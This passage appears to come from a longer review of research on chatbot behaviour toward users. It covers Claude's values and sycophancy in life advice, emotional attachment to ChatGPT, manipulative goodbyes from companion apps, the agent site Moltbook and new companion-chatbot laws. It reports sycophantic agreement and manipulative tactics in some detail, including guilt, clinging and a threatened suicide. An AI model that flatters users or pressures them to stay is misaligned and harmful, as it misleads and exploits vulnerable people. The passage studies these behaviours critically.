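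r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Here O is the number of conversations with both the value and the task, E is the number expected by chance, p is the share with the value and q is the share with the task. Suppose that, in 10,000 conversations, the value "healthy boundaries" appears in 2% and the task is relationship advice in 5%. The number expected to have both by chance is 10. If 60 have both, r is about 16, above the 4.33 that the researchers required.

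In the real data, "healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice, "human agency" with the ethics of technology, and "historical accuracy" with controversial events (r = 24.55). But r also grows with the amount of data. With ten times as many conversations in the same proportions, the r of 16 in the example would rise to about 52. A large r is therefore better evidence that an association exists than that it is strong.

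Claude supported users' values in 42.7% of the conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. In another 6.6% it reframed them, acknowledging the user's concern but suggesting another way of seeing it. These figures include the 36% of conversations in which the classifier found no values to respond to. In the remaining conversations, Claude supported users' values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people asked for harmful or explicit content, and reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships.

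Claude expressed the same value as the user in a fifth of the supportive exchanges where the user had expressed one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was appropriate or sycophantic. A chatbot should write an honest cover letter for someone who wants one, but it may be giving in if it adopts "loyalty" because an angry user demands it.

### Advice about people's lives

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for sycophancy. In about 38,000 conversations, 6% of a sample from March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave only deserved praise.

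It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of all the conversations, and so of about a third of the sycophantic ones. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% against 9%), which they did most often when discussing relationships.

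Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations. It then tested newer models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else changed between the models. Selecting conversations where older models had failed may also have made the new one look better, because some of those failures would not have recurred even with the same model.

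The transcripts don't show what users did next. About 22% mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would otherwise have asked.

Serious problems can affect many people even when they are rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 and found that users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. About one in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's view of reality. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, so an average over all conversations understates the risk in personal ones.

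### Emotional use of ChatGPT

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection towards the chatbot, or the chatbot using a pet name. OpenAI's researchers did this part of the work, and the MIT Media Lab collaborated on the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues.

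The platform study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier for emotional signs more often. But most of the about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. A small number within the top tenth did so in more than half of their conversations.

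Over three months, most power users changed little or showed fewer emotional signs, while a small group showed more. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the changes. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and ChatGPT collects little background information about its users.

In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 platform conversations, most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot's own messages triggered them more often in text. People probably choose voice for more personal conversations, so a company that relied on its platform data alone could easily have concluded that voice itself caused the higher rates.

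Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. A minority in each group considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did showed more emotional signs in their conversations. This gives the classifiers some support, although the evidence comes from about 400 people who chose to respond.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later estimated that about 0.15% of all weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, which would make this about a million people a week.

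OpenAI warns that its estimate may change considerably, because small errors matter when a condition is rare. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are attached, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than four in ten of the people it flags are not attached.

OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in ordinary use. The company itself defined an undesirable reply, trained the model to avoid such replies and measured the result. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 42%. Across these clinical reviews, experts agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases, so replies are hard to judge partly because professionals disagree about what a good one is.

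### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

Companies that sell companion apps have a financial reason to keep people talking, and outside researchers have tested these apps by posing as users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers examined the app's reply.

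| App | Replies judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

GPT-4o played the users in these 1,200 farewells, although the abstract describes them as real. The headline figure of 37% is an average over the first five apps, and including Flourish, a wellness app, would lower it to 31%.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Some readers may find the definition too broad, since a friend might say the same without manipulating anyone. Even without this category, about a quarter of the replies from the first five apps would count as manipulative. In these replies, the chatbot claimed to suffer from being left, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding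 the user back.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companies actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. The chatbots' replies alone can't establish this, because the companies' instructions and training data are hidden. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on such apps. A clingy reply could come from the company's training, from the person who wrote the character, or from romantic fiction in the model's training data. The reply would be manipulative in each case, but the remedy would depend on the source.

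The tactics delay people from leaving. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds, and the other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people carried on, but enjoyment did not. Of 250 people who replied after a manipulative farewell, 75% said again that they wanted to leave.

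*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examines much longer relationships. It draws on 16 young adults who had had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. When one man complained of being tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. Another woman's companion, a character that a different user had based on a mentally ill man from a novel, threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship.

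Some of what these people described was harmless. A woman who felt lonely while travelling was comforted when her companion recommended a nearby restaurant, even though she knew its story about eating there was made up. The man whose companion expressed a fear of being left was using ChatGPT, so such replies also occur outside apps sold as companions.

Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on social media, and the participants chose what to share, so the study can show that the behaviours it reports happen but not how often. Chat histories also can't establish their claim that companies design companions to hold on to users tightly, because the histories record what a companion wrote but not why.

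*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) recorded and annotated the interfaces of five popular companion apps. It found game-like features, erotic content and many dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices that benefit the company. It also cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, so audits of five or six apps cover only a small part of the market.

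### A social network for agents

Agents now also interact outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and people can watch. Many of the agents also work as personal assistants or coding agents, and they often write about their tasks, "my human" and being observed. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta bought the site in March.

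Moltbook's agent count overstates how many agents post. A copy of the homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so over a million agents can't have written a post. Attention is also very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

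*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents during the site's first month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and also enforced those norms in other communities. The researchers think this resembles how people respond to incentives and conform.

The same pattern could arise with little influence between agents. If many of them run on the same backbone model, they may write similar posts in response to the same submolt description, just as agents in the naming game sometimes agreed before they had any memory of one another. Owners may also send their agents to communities that suit them. Researchers can measure how similar the posts are by comparing word sequences or embeddings, as *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) does, but they can't determine the cause from similarity alone.

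It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's content comes from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the platform as having no human users in the loop. But an agent registers with an API key, a kind of password for programs, and doesn't have to be linked to a known person. Someone with the key could post under the agent's name or tell the agent what to write. *Form Without Function* cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found millions of API keys in an exposed database and called Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control".

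Lee and colleagues conclude that public posts can't show how much an agent decided for itself and how much its user directed it. They still consider Moltbook valuable for studying large-scale, open-ended interaction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the posting is social at all or only looks that way.

### Why these records can't isolate a value

Suppose a researcher finds that agents with a warm manner receive 12 comments per post on Moltbook and other agents receive six. It would be tempting to conclude that warmth attracts attention. But suppose also that every post in a large submolt gets 14 comments and every post in a small one gets four, whatever its tone. If warm agents put 80% of their posts in the large submolt and the others put 20% there, the averages are

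warm: 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12

others: 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6

The whole difference comes from where the agents post. A careful researcher would compare agents within the same submolt, but still couldn't observe some causes. An owner who writes a friendly prompt may also pay for a better model, choose livelier subjects or check posts before they are published. In CIVA, by contrast, the researchers knew every resident's prompt and could change one value while keeping the model and the rules the same.

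It is also hard to tell from real conversations how a chatbot's values affect users. Claude expressed emotional validation when it reframed what distressed users said, but this doesn't show that validation calmed or upset them, because they were distressed before Claude replied. Similarly, users who become attached to a warm chatbot may have chosen it because they were lonely, so its warmth may not have caused the attachment.

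The platforms could overcome some of this by running experiments. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some comments on a news site an extra vote and measured how other people then voted. Moltbook could do the same with agents' posts to test whether votes influence agents. Testing the effect of a value would be harder, because owners would have to agree to have a randomly chosen line added to their agents' prompts.

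### Rules for companion chatbots

Governments have begun to regulate these uses without waiting for such experiments. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. It must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

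China's rules on human-like AI interaction have been in force since 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025. The draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a person to take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. It would also have barred companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave, and required the service to stop when a user asked to leave with a button or keyword.

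Telling users that they are talking to an AI may do little by itself. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling an approving reply as AI-written did little to weaken its effect.

The Chinese draft's rule on leaving more directly addresses the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, but keywords may identify only some departures. The researchers searched real conversations from three chatbots for 60 common farewell expressions and found at least one in only 12% to 23% of the conversations. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so the rule might work best for the heaviest users.

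Evidence on the effects of either set of rules is still lacking. De Freitas and colleagues carried out their audit before both took effect, and researchers could repeat it with accounts in China and in a country without such a rule. The effect of the rule would be

E = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A₀ and A₁ are the shares of manipulative goodbyes in China before and after the rule, and B₀ and B₁ are the shares in the other country. If the share fell from 40% to 20% in China and from 40% to 32% elsewhere, E would be −12 percentage points. The researchers would need earlier recordings from both countries, and a company that changed its app everywhere in response to the Chinese rule would make the effect look smaller than it was.
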